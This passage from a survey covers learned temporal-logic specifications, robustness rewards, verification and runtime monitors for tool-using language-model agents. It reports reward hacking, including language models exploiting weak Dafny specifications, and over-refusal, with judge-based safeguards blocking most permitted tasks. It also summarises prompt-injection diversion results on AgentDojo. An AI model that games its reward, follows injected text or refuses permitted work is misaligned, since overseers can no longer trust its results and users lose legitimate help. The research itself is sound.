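4. Mine an STL formula that separates the safe drives from the unsafe ones using only the remaining data.

They tried this on two simulated tasks. In one, a car uses a camera to follow a black car and may mistake a dark box at the roadside for it. In the other, a car has to change lanes to avoid hitting traffic cones. Each task had 2,000 drives for training and 400 for testing. About 15% of the drives were unsafe in the first task and 5% in the second.

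When unsafe drives are this rare, the formula "true", which every drive satisfies, has a low misclassification rate, and one of the older miners in the comparison returned it. Nesterini and colleagues therefore count errors separately for safe and unsafe drives, and add a large penalty if a formula misclassifies more than 70% of either group. They mine ten short formulas from different batches of 200 drives, and predict that a drive is safe if the formulas' robustness values add up to a positive number.

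| | Following a car | Traffic cones |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drives detected | 77% | 96% |
| Alarms that were correct | 95% | 81% |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Accuracy of always predicting "safe" | 83% | 94% |

The figures are averages over ten repetitions. In the first task, the monitors detected 53 of the 69 unsafe test drives and raised about three false alarms. The 81% overstates how well they did in the second task. An accuracy of 93% means about 28 errors in 400 drives, and only about one was a missed violation. The other 27 must be false alarms, so there were more false alarms than unsafe drives. Probably most repetitions had few false alarms and one or two had a great many.

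One of the mined formulas for the first task was F<sub>≥321</sub> G(black pixels < 37.6). On a finite trace, "eventually always" depends only on the last reading. Because the last 100 steps are cut, a drive needs more than 421 steps to have any reading at step 321 or later. For such drives (the average was 1,748 steps), the formula checks the number of black pixels only once, 100 steps before the drive ends. This is weaker than Nesterini and colleagues' interpretation, that the car should not get too close to any black object. Their example from the second task also checks only the last reading.

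A monitor in a car on the road can't identify that moment, because the end of the drive isn't known in advance. It would have to check the pixel count continually and could raise a false alarm at any step. The published figures are based on one verdict per drive, so they don't measure how often this would happen. The simulated sensors were also free of noise.

### Robustness as a reward or a loss

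A policy is the part of a system that chooses its actions. In reinforcement learning, a program runs the policy for an episode, computes a reward and adjusts the policy to increase it. Robustness can serve as the reward. Suppose the formula is "at some point the robot is less than 1 metre from its charger". An episode in which the robot gets no closer than 3 metres scores −2, and one in which it gets within 1.5 metres scores −0.5. Both fail, but the second scores higher, so the program can adjust the policy towards getting closer to the charger.

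Most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for rewards that depend only on the current state and action, while robustness depends on the whole episode. Adding the history to the state would solve this, but Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) note in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* that long, nested formulas then produce an unmanageable number of states. They instead convert the formula into an automaton, which stores the relevant history compactly and supplies a reward at every step. Their policies satisfied the formulas more often than policies trained with earlier robustness-based methods.

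If the system's equations of motion are known and differentiable, a program can instead calculate how the final robustness changes with each parameter of the policy. Training then minimises the negative robustness, usually computed with smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum.

A formula can also be a hard constraint instead of part of the reward. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026), the reward covers only the main goal, such as saving energy, and every training episode has to satisfy the STL formula.

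### Policies and programs built from learned formulas

*Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns a formula and a policy together. One neural network infers an STL formula that separates an expert's traces from negative ones. A second network, the policy, learns to maximise the formula's robustness. The method then labels the policy's traces as negative, adds them to the data and infers a new formula. It repeats this until no formula it finds fully separates the policy's traces from the expert's.

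Their first test used 300 demonstrations in which a robot goes to region A or B, then to region C, and always avoids an obstacle. After four rounds, the formula was

(F<sub>2–14</sub> (d<sub>A</sub> < 1.5) ∨ F<sub>4–12</sub> (d<sub>B</sub> < 0.86)) ∧ F<sub>12–20</sub> (d<sub>C</sub> < 0.69),

where d<sub>A</sub>, d<sub>B</sub> and d<sub>C</sub> are the distances to the centres of the regions. The obstacle is missing. Liu and colleagues explain that the formula classifies the data without it and that their method favours simple formulas. They report that the final policy carried out the task, but a policy that drove through the obstacle could satisfy the same formula.

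In the second test, a car approaches a crosswalk and can't see whether anyone is crossing, so it has to infer this from whether the car in the next lane brakes. After one round of training on 800 labelled traces, the policy drove so fast that it stopped far ahead of the other car when there was a pedestrian. Liu and colleagues call this dangerous and note that the original data contained no such behaviour. The negative traces from the policy itself fixed the problem, and the final formula keeps the speed below 5.55 in the critical period.

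Kouteili and colleagues synthesize a program from the mined formula instead of training a neural policy. The resulting controller satisfies the formula by construction, so when their FrozenLake player fell into a hole, the error was in the formula. They mine a goal ("eventually") and a safety rule ("always") separately, because the smallest formula that separates won games from lost ones is often just "reach the goal".

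The method used 12 won and 12 lost games to produce controllers that won all 50 test games on new FrozenLake boards. Programs that imitated the moves in won games won at most 42 of the 50, even with 1,000 demonstrations on varied boards.

Another game, CliffWalking, shows how much this success depends on the training boards. The player has to get from one bottom corner to the other around a cliff. When all the training games had a cliff one row high, the program learned that a player in the bottom row must be in the first or last column, which is correct for that cliff. On boards with cliffs up to three rows high, the controller won only 17 of 50 games, whether it had learned from 4 or 20 games of each kind. When the training boards varied in size, the learned safety rule referred to the height of the cliff, and the controller won all 50.

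A formula's vector can also steer a model that generates signals. Saveri and colleagues trained such a model on 1,000 random formulas, each paired with 200 simulated epidemics that satisfied it. Given a new formula's stl2vec embedding, the model produces signals meant to satisfy that formula. For the median formula, average robustness rose from 0.09 for ordinary simulated epidemics to 0.90 for the generated signals, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the lower quartile, the generated signals averaged −0.62, slightly worse than the ordinary simulations at −0.51. Ordinary epidemics may hardly ever satisfy some of these formulas. A program that uses the model can check each signal with a monitor and discard those that fail, but for such formulas few signals may remain.

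### What a proof needs besides the formula

To prove that a system satisfies a formula, engineers need a model of the system and its surroundings. For a learned system, the model includes the policy and the set of possible starting states, and it has to define every predicate in the formula. This makes some mined formulas awkward to verify. For the monitor formula about black pixels, engineers would have to model the camera and everything it might see. Verifying the designers' original rule about distance would be easier and more useful.

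The usual way to verify a neural controller is reachability analysis, which computes a set that contains every state the system could reach. Suppose a room must stay at 19 degrees or above. It starts between 20 and 21 degrees and loses 0.8 degrees per step, and a verifier has shown that the network's heating adds between 0.5 and 1 degree. After one step, the temperature is between 19.7 and 21.2 degrees, so the requirement still holds. If the same heating bounds apply at every step, the range after four steps is 18.8 to 21.8 degrees, and the proof fails. The real room may never get that cold, because the network probably heats more when the temperature drops, but a simple range leaves out how the heating depends on the temperature.

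More precise shapes reduce the problem but require more computation. Another method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, works backwards from the forbidden states, traditionally on a grid. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply the method to controllers when the system's state is uncertain, and *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis* (2026) combines reachability with STL.

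Realistic proofs about neural controllers therefore cover a known model with few variables, a limited set of starting states and usually a limited time, which excludes a car in ordinary traffic.

When a proof fails, the counterexample can go back into training. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) does this for policies learned from demonstrations. The rule in its first example limits the probability of entering an unsafe cell of an 8 × 8 grid within 64 steps. The agent moves at random 20% of the time, so no policy can control its path completely.

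They first trained a policy by imitation alone, on 10,000 demonstrations that all reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. The learned policy entered an unsafe cell with a probability of 82.6%. It had learned where the goal was, but it treated unsafe cells like any others.

Their own method alternates between a learner and a model checker:

1. The learner estimates the reward that the expert seems to be maximising, and computes the best policy for it.
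2. The model checker calculates the policy's probability of entering an unsafe cell.
3. If the probability is too high, the checker returns a set of unsafe paths whose combined probability exceeds the limit.
4. The learner looks for a new reward that keeps the policy close to the expert and far from these paths.

The learned policy had a 19.0% chance of entering an unsafe cell when the limit was 20%, and a 4.2% chance when the limit was 5%. Zhou and Li prove that if the program starts from a safe policy, it also returns a safe one. The proof holds for the model given to the checker. In their other two tests, they built that model from sampled data, so it only approximates the real dynamics.

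One of those tests was to balance a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. The rule forbids the pole to lean more than 20 degrees to one side while the cart is too far over on the same side:

| Permitted probability of a violation | Calculated probability | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (imitation only) | 49.1% | 165 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
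| Safest possible policy | 0.0% | 8 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall, which satisfies the safety rule because the cart never moves far. Zhou and Li wrote their rules by hand. The same procedure would work with a mined formula, but it would then guarantee only that the policy satisfies that formula.

### Why a separating formula is not yet a requirement

The main objection to training a system on a mined formula is that the formula has proved itself only on behaviour that somebody recorded. The argument runs as follows:

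1. The miner chose the formula because it separates the acceptable traces in the data from the unacceptable ones.
2. Other formulas separate the same traces equally well and differ only on traces outside the data, so the labels don't show which formula is right there.
3. Training does not look for traces like the recorded ones. It looks for any trace with a high score that the system can produce.
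4. Some of these traces may be unacceptable, and they may score higher or be easier to produce than acceptable ones.
5. A system trained on the formula may therefore behave unacceptably, even if the formula made no errors on the data.

Take the human activity formula that Candussio and colleagues found. Apart from the first two readings, it requires x ≥ 33.62 throughout, where x measures how much a person's acceleration varies. It separated people who were moving from people who were resting without an error. Now suppose an engineer uses it as a reward to teach a humanoid robot to walk around. The readings below are invented:

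| Behaviour | Lowest value of x | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Walking steadily | 40 | 6.4 |
| Walking, with one short pause | 30 | −3.6 |
| Shaking violently on the spot | 90 | 56.4 |

The robot gets by far the best score when it shakes. Nobody in the recordings did this, so the miner could fit the recordings with a formula that doesn't rule it out. Proving that the robot satisfies the formula would not reveal the problem, because the shaking robot does satisfy it at every moment.

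The pause also shows that one moment can decide the whole score, because robustness is built from minima and maxima. A single low reading under "always" gives an hour of good walking a low score. Under "eventually", a robot that touches its charger once and drives away scores as well as one that stays to charge. "Or" has a similar effect. The experts in Liu and colleagues' study used both regions A and B, but the robot tended to go to B from every starting point because visiting A as well would not have raised its score.

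The first premise is true by construction, and the second follows because more than one formula can fit the same finite data. The third describes ordinary optimisation, though engineers can restrict the search. Whether the fourth is true depends on the formula and the environment. It is false for the final FrozenLake formula, because on those boards every game that satisfies the formula is a proper win. So a low misclassification rate is not enough evidence that training on a mined formula will work, but the argument doesn't show that such training must fail.

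The objection largely doesn't apply to monitoring, because a monitor doesn't search for new traces. But it does apply if engineers retrain the system to trigger fewer alarms.

### Experiments on exploited formal rewards

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of solving the intended task. The clearest measurement of reward hacking with a formal reward comes from program verification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a program against a formal specification, and rewarded them when the verifier accepted their program.

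During training, the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But Tan found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Tan then removed the tasks with weak specifications and trained with several attempts per task. This time the share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks and the training method both changed, so the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much of the first result came from exploitation.

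*SpecRL* (2026) trains a model to write specifications. An empty specification, such as "the result satisfies true", can score higher than a meaningful attempt that fails verification, so the training program gives empty specifications no reward. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), some model-written specifications accepted wrong outputs, such as pairs of numbers that should have had no common factor greater than 1 but did. A verifier using such a specification could approve an incorrect program.

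These specifications describe a program's inputs and outputs, and none is a temporal formula mined from traces. For mined formulas, the evidence is limited to individual cases, such as the fast car and the FrozenLake player. No experiment has measured how often training on a mined formula leads to exploitation.

A policy can also satisfy a temporal formula without ever putting part of it to use. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, gives a FrozenLake example with two marked squares, "act" and "reset":

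F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One visits "act" and later "reset", and the other avoids "act", so the last clause of the formula never applies. Both satisfy the formula and receive the same reward. To distinguish them, Bacchiani checks whether each path would still satisfy the formula if "reset" were impossible, which turns the last clause into G ¬act. Only the second path passes this stricter test, because it doesn't rely on a reset to satisfy the formula. The larger the share of successful traces that pass, the less the policy's success depends on being able to reset.

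A formula can hold in every test and still be weak evidence of safety. For example, a robot satisfies "after every alarm, it eventually stops" if no alarm ever sounds. Engineers might check whether a clause affected training by weakening it and training again. Bacchiani proves that this comparison can mislead, because the same policy may be perfect under both versions.

### How well the safeguards work

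Counterexample loops have worked best so far. Two falls were enough to correct the FrozenLake formula, and a few rounds corrected the fast car. But a loop finds only failures that can occur in its training environment, which is why extra games on the same cliff board didn't help. It also needs a way to recognise failure. FrozenLake ends the game when the player falls into a hole, but few real tasks have such a clear signal. Liu and colleagues avoid having to recognise failure by labelling every trace from the policy as negative, including good ones. This pushes the formula towards the expert's habits, which may be stricter than the actual requirement.

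Another safeguard is to reserve a second formula for checking the trained system. This helps only if the two formulas miss different violations. With the four formulas mined for the simulated train, a controller trained on A and checked with B could start speeding after step 60 and still pass, whereas checking with C would reveal the speeding. The check also loses its value if engineers keep retraining until the system passes, because the second formula then becomes part of the training.

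*Video2STL* (2026) derives STL formulas from videos with a vision-language model and sets aside some successful robot runs to test whether each formula accepts them. This test can expose a formula that is too strict but not one that is too loose, since even the formula "true" would accept every run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording measures of real task success separately from the reward. For the shaking robot, measuring how far it had walked would reveal the problem.

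Engineers can also add their own rules to the learned formula. Liu and colleagues added a speed limit of 10 to the crosswalk formula. When they later lowered it to 4 for imaginary roadworks and retrained the policy, the car obeyed the new limit, although the expert had driven faster. The method depends on people thinking of the right rule. The car drove dangerously fast in the first round even though the limit of 10 was apparently already in place. For the walking robot, an upper limit on x would prevent violent shaking, but gentler shaking would still satisfy the formula.

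Keeping the policy close to the demonstrations addresses the third premise directly, because it stops the search from moving far from recorded behaviour. How well this works depends on how closeness is measured. Zhou and Li's imitation-only policy was trained to match the expert's average features, such as proximity to certain cells, and still entered unsafe cells 82.6% of the time. Staying close also limits what the system can learn. For example, the car could obey the roadworks limit only by driving more slowly than any expert in the data.

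## Requirements for language-model agents and general-purpose AI

A language-model agent acts through tools, such as a function that looks up a purchase or issues a refund. Each tool call has a name, arguments and a result, and software between the model and its tools can record all three. The sequence of calls is a trace, so a rule about the order of calls can be written as a temporal formula. Such rules are much easier to write than rules about camera images, because the log already consists of named events.

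### A refund rule on a short trace

Take the rule "confirm the customer's identity before issuing a refund". In LTLf this is (¬refund) W identify, the same form as the rule about shipping and payment. Suppose an agent makes three calls and proposes a fourth:

| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | look up the user by email | user 17 |
| 1 | open order 5 | order 5 belongs to user 17 |
| 2 | refund order 5 | paid |
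| 3 | refund order 8 | (proposed; order 8 belongs to user 23) |

If step 0 counts as "identify", the formula is already true and accepts any number of refunds, including the one at step 3. But the agent never identified user 23. The rule has to link the refund to the right customer:

∀o G(refund(o) → O identified(owner(o))).

Here ∀o means "for every order o", and O φ ("once φ") means that φ held at some earlier step. At step 2 the owner is user 17, whom the agent identified at step 0, so the formula allows the refund. At step 3 the owner is user 23, so the refund violates the formula, and a monitor that checks calls before they run can block the refund.

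Some rules require an action instead of forbidding one. An example is "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation", written G(refund → F confirm). If a refund hasn't been confirmed, the verdict stays "unknown" until the session ends. A monitor can remind the agent to send the confirmation, but it can't produce one by blocking the agent's calls.

### Where the rules come from

Four recent systems check formulas of this kind on agents. Agent-C (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, 2025) checks each call while the model is generating it. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enforces the rules stated in "skills", packages of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent can load. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses one set of formulas to score, restrict and train agents. ContrAgent (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision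 of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, 2026) pairs each requirement on the agent with an assumption about its environment, such as "the policy service returns valid limits".

| System | Source of the requirement | Guarantee | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | People write it; in one test a model did | Every run that ends normally satisfies the formula | 44% more time per task |
| VIGIL | A model drafts it from skill documents | The verdict is correct for the drafted rule and the recorded events | 4.4 s per trace |
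| AgentLTL | Software derives it from correct reference traces; in real use, experts would write it | The score is exact, but the milder blocking mode only warns | 317 GPU-hours for training |
| ContrAgent | People write it, or a model extracts it from documents or traces | Every reported violation is real, though the report may come late | 0.16 ms per call |

Very little of this work is requirement mining. AgentLTL comes close, but each reference trace comes from a program that already carries out the procedure correctly, so the formulas restate a known procedure.

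ContrAgent is the only one of the four that mines recorded agent behaviour. Xiao and colleagues extracted contracts from runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether text from outside sources can divert the agent to an unwanted task. On replay, the share of runs in which the unwanted task succeeded fell from 18.0% to 1.7% with the mined contracts, and to 5.3% with contracts built without those recordings. But they scored the mined contracts on the same runs they had mined, which they call an in-sample diagnostic. None of the four systems therefore shows that a formula mined from some agent runs works on others.

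Businesses usually already have a written policy, which may explain why researchers prefer to translate documents. Mining requirements from ordinary runs would also pick up the agents' mistakes, just as inferring a speed limit from speeding drivers gives a limit that is too high. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the airline's policy in 30% of ordinary tasks.

Translation can also change a rule. In one of VIGIL's false alarms, a skill restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the model's draft left out "bulk", so the monitor flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. Hand-written formulas can have similar gaps. The retail policy that Kamath and colleagues formalise lets an agent identify customers by email, or by name and postcode. Their printed formula covers only email, so on its own it would block some legitimate runs.

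### Compliance and cost

Before each call, Agent-C asks a solver whether the trace with that call added could still be continued in a way that satisfies the formula. If it couldn't, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model generate another. Kamath and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. With Agent-C, every run complied. The table shows compliance without it, and the share of tasks that each agent completed while complying:

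| Agent and task | Compliance without Agent-C | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 38% | 43% |

The 100% compliance follows from the proof, so it isn't evidence that the formulas capture the policy. The completion rates are more informative. On the airline tasks, Agent-C eliminated violations in 30% of Claude's runs, but completed tasks rose by less than two percentage points, so most of those runs must have ended without a violation but also without completing the task. That is still an improvement if a violation would have cost somebody money.

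Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with other safeguards on SOPBench, which gives agents explicit operating procedures in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. The procedures allow some of the tasks, and the agent should refuse the others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
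| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The two alternatives block as many forbidden tasks, or nearly as many, but they also block many permitted ones. The comparison favors ContrAgent because SOPBench supplies its procedures in a structured form that is easy to convert into formulas. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and stronger models may follow a prompt with fewer needless refusals.

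A compliance figure also depends on which rules are formalised. For τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Xiao and colleagues kept the 37 rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and call order, and left out rules that need facts from the database. Of the Claude 3.7 runs that τ²-bench counted as successful, 97% to 99% broke the same one of these rules, a ban on messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. This violates the written policy, but it is much less serious than refunding the wrong person.

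VIGIL starts from ordinary prose, which is harder. On 152 labelled runs, it detected 69 of 72 violations and raised false alarms on 8 of 80 compliant runs. A language model that directly judged the whole trace detected 48 violations and raised 5 false alarms. Drafting the rules with a language model takes 4.05 of VIGIL's 4.4 seconds per trace, and the solver takes 0.27. Developers could draft the rules once for each skill and reuse them.

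Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills. It raised 44 alerts, 34 of which they confirmed as violations. Some of the faults were in the skill documents. One NVIDIA skill did not limit how often an agent could resubmit a failed computing job, a problem NVIDIA acknowledged. A faithful translation of that document into a formula would not have contained the limit, so Li and colleagues had to supply the missing rule themselves.

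AgentLTL gives partial credit by scoring an agent as 1 minus the weight of the violated rules divided by the weight of all rules. An agent that breaks one rule of weight 2 out of a total weight of 8 scores 0.75. When AgentLTL blocked violating calls with a warning, the average score rose for five of seven models, for example from 0.79 to 0.96 for Gemma 4 31B, and fell slightly for the other two, which were strong models. A stricter mode that ended the run after repeated violations was the worst setting for four of the seven models, because agents could no longer recover from mistakes.

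Elkoussy and Perez then trained the small model Qwen3-4B with a reward that was half compliance score, a quarter correct answers and a quarter closeness to the reference trace. On two kinds of procedure left out of training, average compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and correct answers from 8% to 46%. This is encouraging evidence that training on trace formulas can generalize beyond the training examples. However, the tools only did arithmetic, and because the reward also counted correct answers, the experiment can't show how much the formulas contributed.

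### What the log records

A replay study suggests that the choice of logic often matters less than what the benchmark recorded. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran monitors on existing recordings, without running any agent. They wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting data, paying money or sending information out. The first was

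G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a)).

The rules flagged 70.1% of the AgentDojo runs in which GPT-4o carried out the unwanted task, but also 29.3% of its ordinary runs. The false-alarm rate is high because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo recordings contains an approval, so "approved" is always false and the formula reduces to G ¬destructive. A list of forbidden words would have given the same verdicts. On STAC, a second set of recordings, the choice of monitoring program made no difference either, since three standalone programs and the researchers' own reference monitor all flagged the same 347 of 483 runs.

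The logic became useful when the log contained the right information. For bank transfers, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule "every payment needs an approval" with "the payee must already appear in the account's records". The share of ordinary banking runs that raised false alarms fell from 44% to 24%, while the detection rate fell only from 79% to 70%.

AgentDojo couldn't have recorded approvals because its user sends one message at the start and gets no later turn to approve anything. In τ-bench, users send about seven messages per conversation, and in 52.5% of 1,980 recordings the user explicitly gives permission before the agent changes anything. But that permission is only a sentence in the chat, so Kamath and colleagues had to add a tool that only records that the user has agreed.

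Time limits are impossible to check on any of the three sets of agent recordings in the study, because none has timestamps. A rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" has no truth value on such a log. Kekatos and colleagues therefore propose that every event should have twelve fields:

- when it happened, in which session, and who acted
- the tool, the action, the object and the recipient
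- the source of the information, and how far the system trusts that source
- an approval number, and the state before and after

The same gap limits mining. From recordings without approvals, a miner could at best learn "never delete" instead of "delete only after approval".

### The case for guaranteed safety

Rules about refunds cover a small part of what an agent may do. The most ambitious argument for formal objectives comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Seshia. They argue that tests can't give enough assurance, partly because powerful AI is likely to create situations unlike the tested ones. For high-stakes systems they therefore want a quantitative guarantee, which needs three components:

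- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't

Another advantage of a written specification is that regulators and the public can read it and object to it. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect costs to fall as developers reuse specifications and their verification methods for later systems.

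The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is about 90% for ε = 0.0001 but only about 37% for ε = 0.001.

Critics could say that the world is too complicated to model this accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous, complicated plans would show that accurate models are possible. The last reply is weaker, because an AI could plan well with an internal model that no person or verifier can inspect.

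They rank specifications by how much safety each kind would give *if it worked*:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges rely on their intuitions |
| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties |
| 4 | A logical formula whose predicates include neural networks |
| 5 | A formula built from parts that AI wrote and people audited |
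| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | Everything that people want, in every context |

By these definitions, a language model that judges traces against a written policy is at level 2, and Agent-C's hand-written rules are at level 3. A mined formula reaches level 5 only after people have audited it, and the validation experiments suggest that people do this poorly. If the formula contains a learned predicate, it belongs at level 4. VIGIL's drafted rules also need review before they reach level 5.

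Dalrymple and colleagues note that learning is difficult because most kinds of data can't single out one reward function, even in unlimited quantity, and because the result depends heavily on assumptions about how people behave. They cite the LTL learner by Neider and Gavran among the approaches that go beyond rewards. Formulas are easier to inspect than a learned reward but, as with rewards, several can fit the same data.

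As of 2026, the agent systems achieve a modest part of this programme. They specify limited properties and check them with programs, but they don't model what happens after a call. Agent-C can guarantee that an identity check comes before any refund, but not that the money reaches the right person. ContrAgent's assumptions about the environment are a first step towards a world model, though they only state conditions and don't predict outcomes.

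### Whether harm, honesty and intent can be formalised

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the main objections to their own proposal. The first is that harm is hard to specify. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on that person's health, money and later choices, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

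One could instead forbid advice that the system *believes* to be harmful, but a verifier would then have to find out what the system believes, which nobody can do reliably for a black-box model. Checking for honesty also requires knowing what the system believes, because a false statement may be a mistake rather than a lie. Following instructions is just as hard to define, since a system can do what someone literally asked and still miss what they meant.

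A measurable substitute can also stop being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law), as with the robot that shakes to satisfy a formula for walking. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require that a system be able to satisfy a specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. The robot would then no longer get a higher score for shaking, but shaking would still count as a pass.

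Their replies mostly narrow the task:

- Many systems don't need a general definition of harm. A car can have a rule about collisions, and a translated program only has to behave like the original.
- A rule can be stricter than necessary. It may forbid some harmless actions as long as it forbids all the harmful ones.
- Researchers have proposed mathematical definitions of harm and causation.
- Other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should optimise.
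- AI can help by proposing specifications and finding cases on which two candidates differ.

The first reply is convincing for narrow systems, and the agent experiments support it. It doesn't help with a general assistant, whose users may ask about anything. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples range from code translation, where they ask for equivalent programs, to a household robot, where they ask that "no harm comes to humans", which restates the problem. The fourth reply shows only that rival approaches share the difficulty. The last reply resembles the distinguishing queries for LTLf, and it too depends on someone who can say which answer is right.

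### Predicates that need a judge

Whether a program can check a formula depends on its atomic predicates. ContrAgent's vocabulary consists of tests that a program can run on the log and the session's counters, such as which tool the agent called or how many tokens it has used. Other predicates need somebody, or another model, to interpret what happened:

| Predicate | What decides it |
|---|---|
| The agent called the refund tool | The tool's name in the log |
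| The refund is at most 42 dollars | An argument of the call |
| The agent has made fewer than three refunds | A counter |
| The customer agreed to the refund | An approval field, or a judgement about the chat if there is none |
| The advice is harmful | A judgement about its likely effects |
| The agent lied | A judgement about what the agent believed |

Even the simple tests involve choices, such as how to classify tools. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into risky types by keywords in their names. At first, their keyword "ack", for an acknowledgement, also matched tools with "Slack" in the name, so the monitor recorded approvals that hadn't happened. With the same formulas, the false-alarm rate on AgentDojo ranged from 26% to 44% across four ways of sorting the tools.

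The choice of vocabulary greatly affects how many unsafe records a method flags in R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The five general rules flagged 24% of the unsafe records, while ContrAgent flagged 87%. Xiao and colleagues built their contracts from R-Judge's own list of risk types, and the contracts could also match patterns in the text, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method would do on unfamiliar risks. Both groups say the cases they missed, such as misleading or unsafe advice, depend on meaning.

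Pattern matching can stand in for checking meaning, but the two may give different results. To catch answers that a model made up or recalled from training, Elkoussy and Perez tested the rule that every name, file path and number in an agent's answer must appear in some tool's output. An answer that declines to help contains none of these, so it passes automatically. In the larger models, most of the improvement from a stricter prompt came from refusals.

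They also compared the rule with a language model that judged whether the tool outputs supported the answer. The two agreed on 77.6% of traces, only slightly more than the roughly 75% expected by chance, given that the rule passed 20.9% of answers and the judge passed 6.4%.

Using a learned model as the predicate, as at level 4 of the ladder, brings back the problem that formal requirements were supposed to solve. Suppose "harmful" in the requirement G ¬harmful is the output of a neural classifier. A verifier could prove that an agent never sends a message the classifier labels harmful, but this ensures the messages are harmless only if the classifier catches every harmful one. Engineers trained the classifier on examples because they couldn't write a definition of harm. To verify it, they would need a formal definition, which they could then use in the formula instead of the classifier.

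Temporal operators can also compound a classifier's errors. If the classifier wrongly flags each harmless message with 1% probability, independently, then "always not harmful" fails on 63% of harmless conversations with 100 messages (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). Raising the classifier's threshold reduces these false alarms but lets more harmful messages pass. If engineers train the agent on the formula, they reward any harmful message that the classifier misses.

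This problem is more serious for some learned predicates than for others. Any reader of a chat would usually give the same answer to "Did the customer agree to this refund?", so engineers can label a few thousand conversations and measure how often a classifier gets it wrong. People disagree about which borderline cases are "harmful", so the measured error rate for that predicate depends on who supplied the labels.
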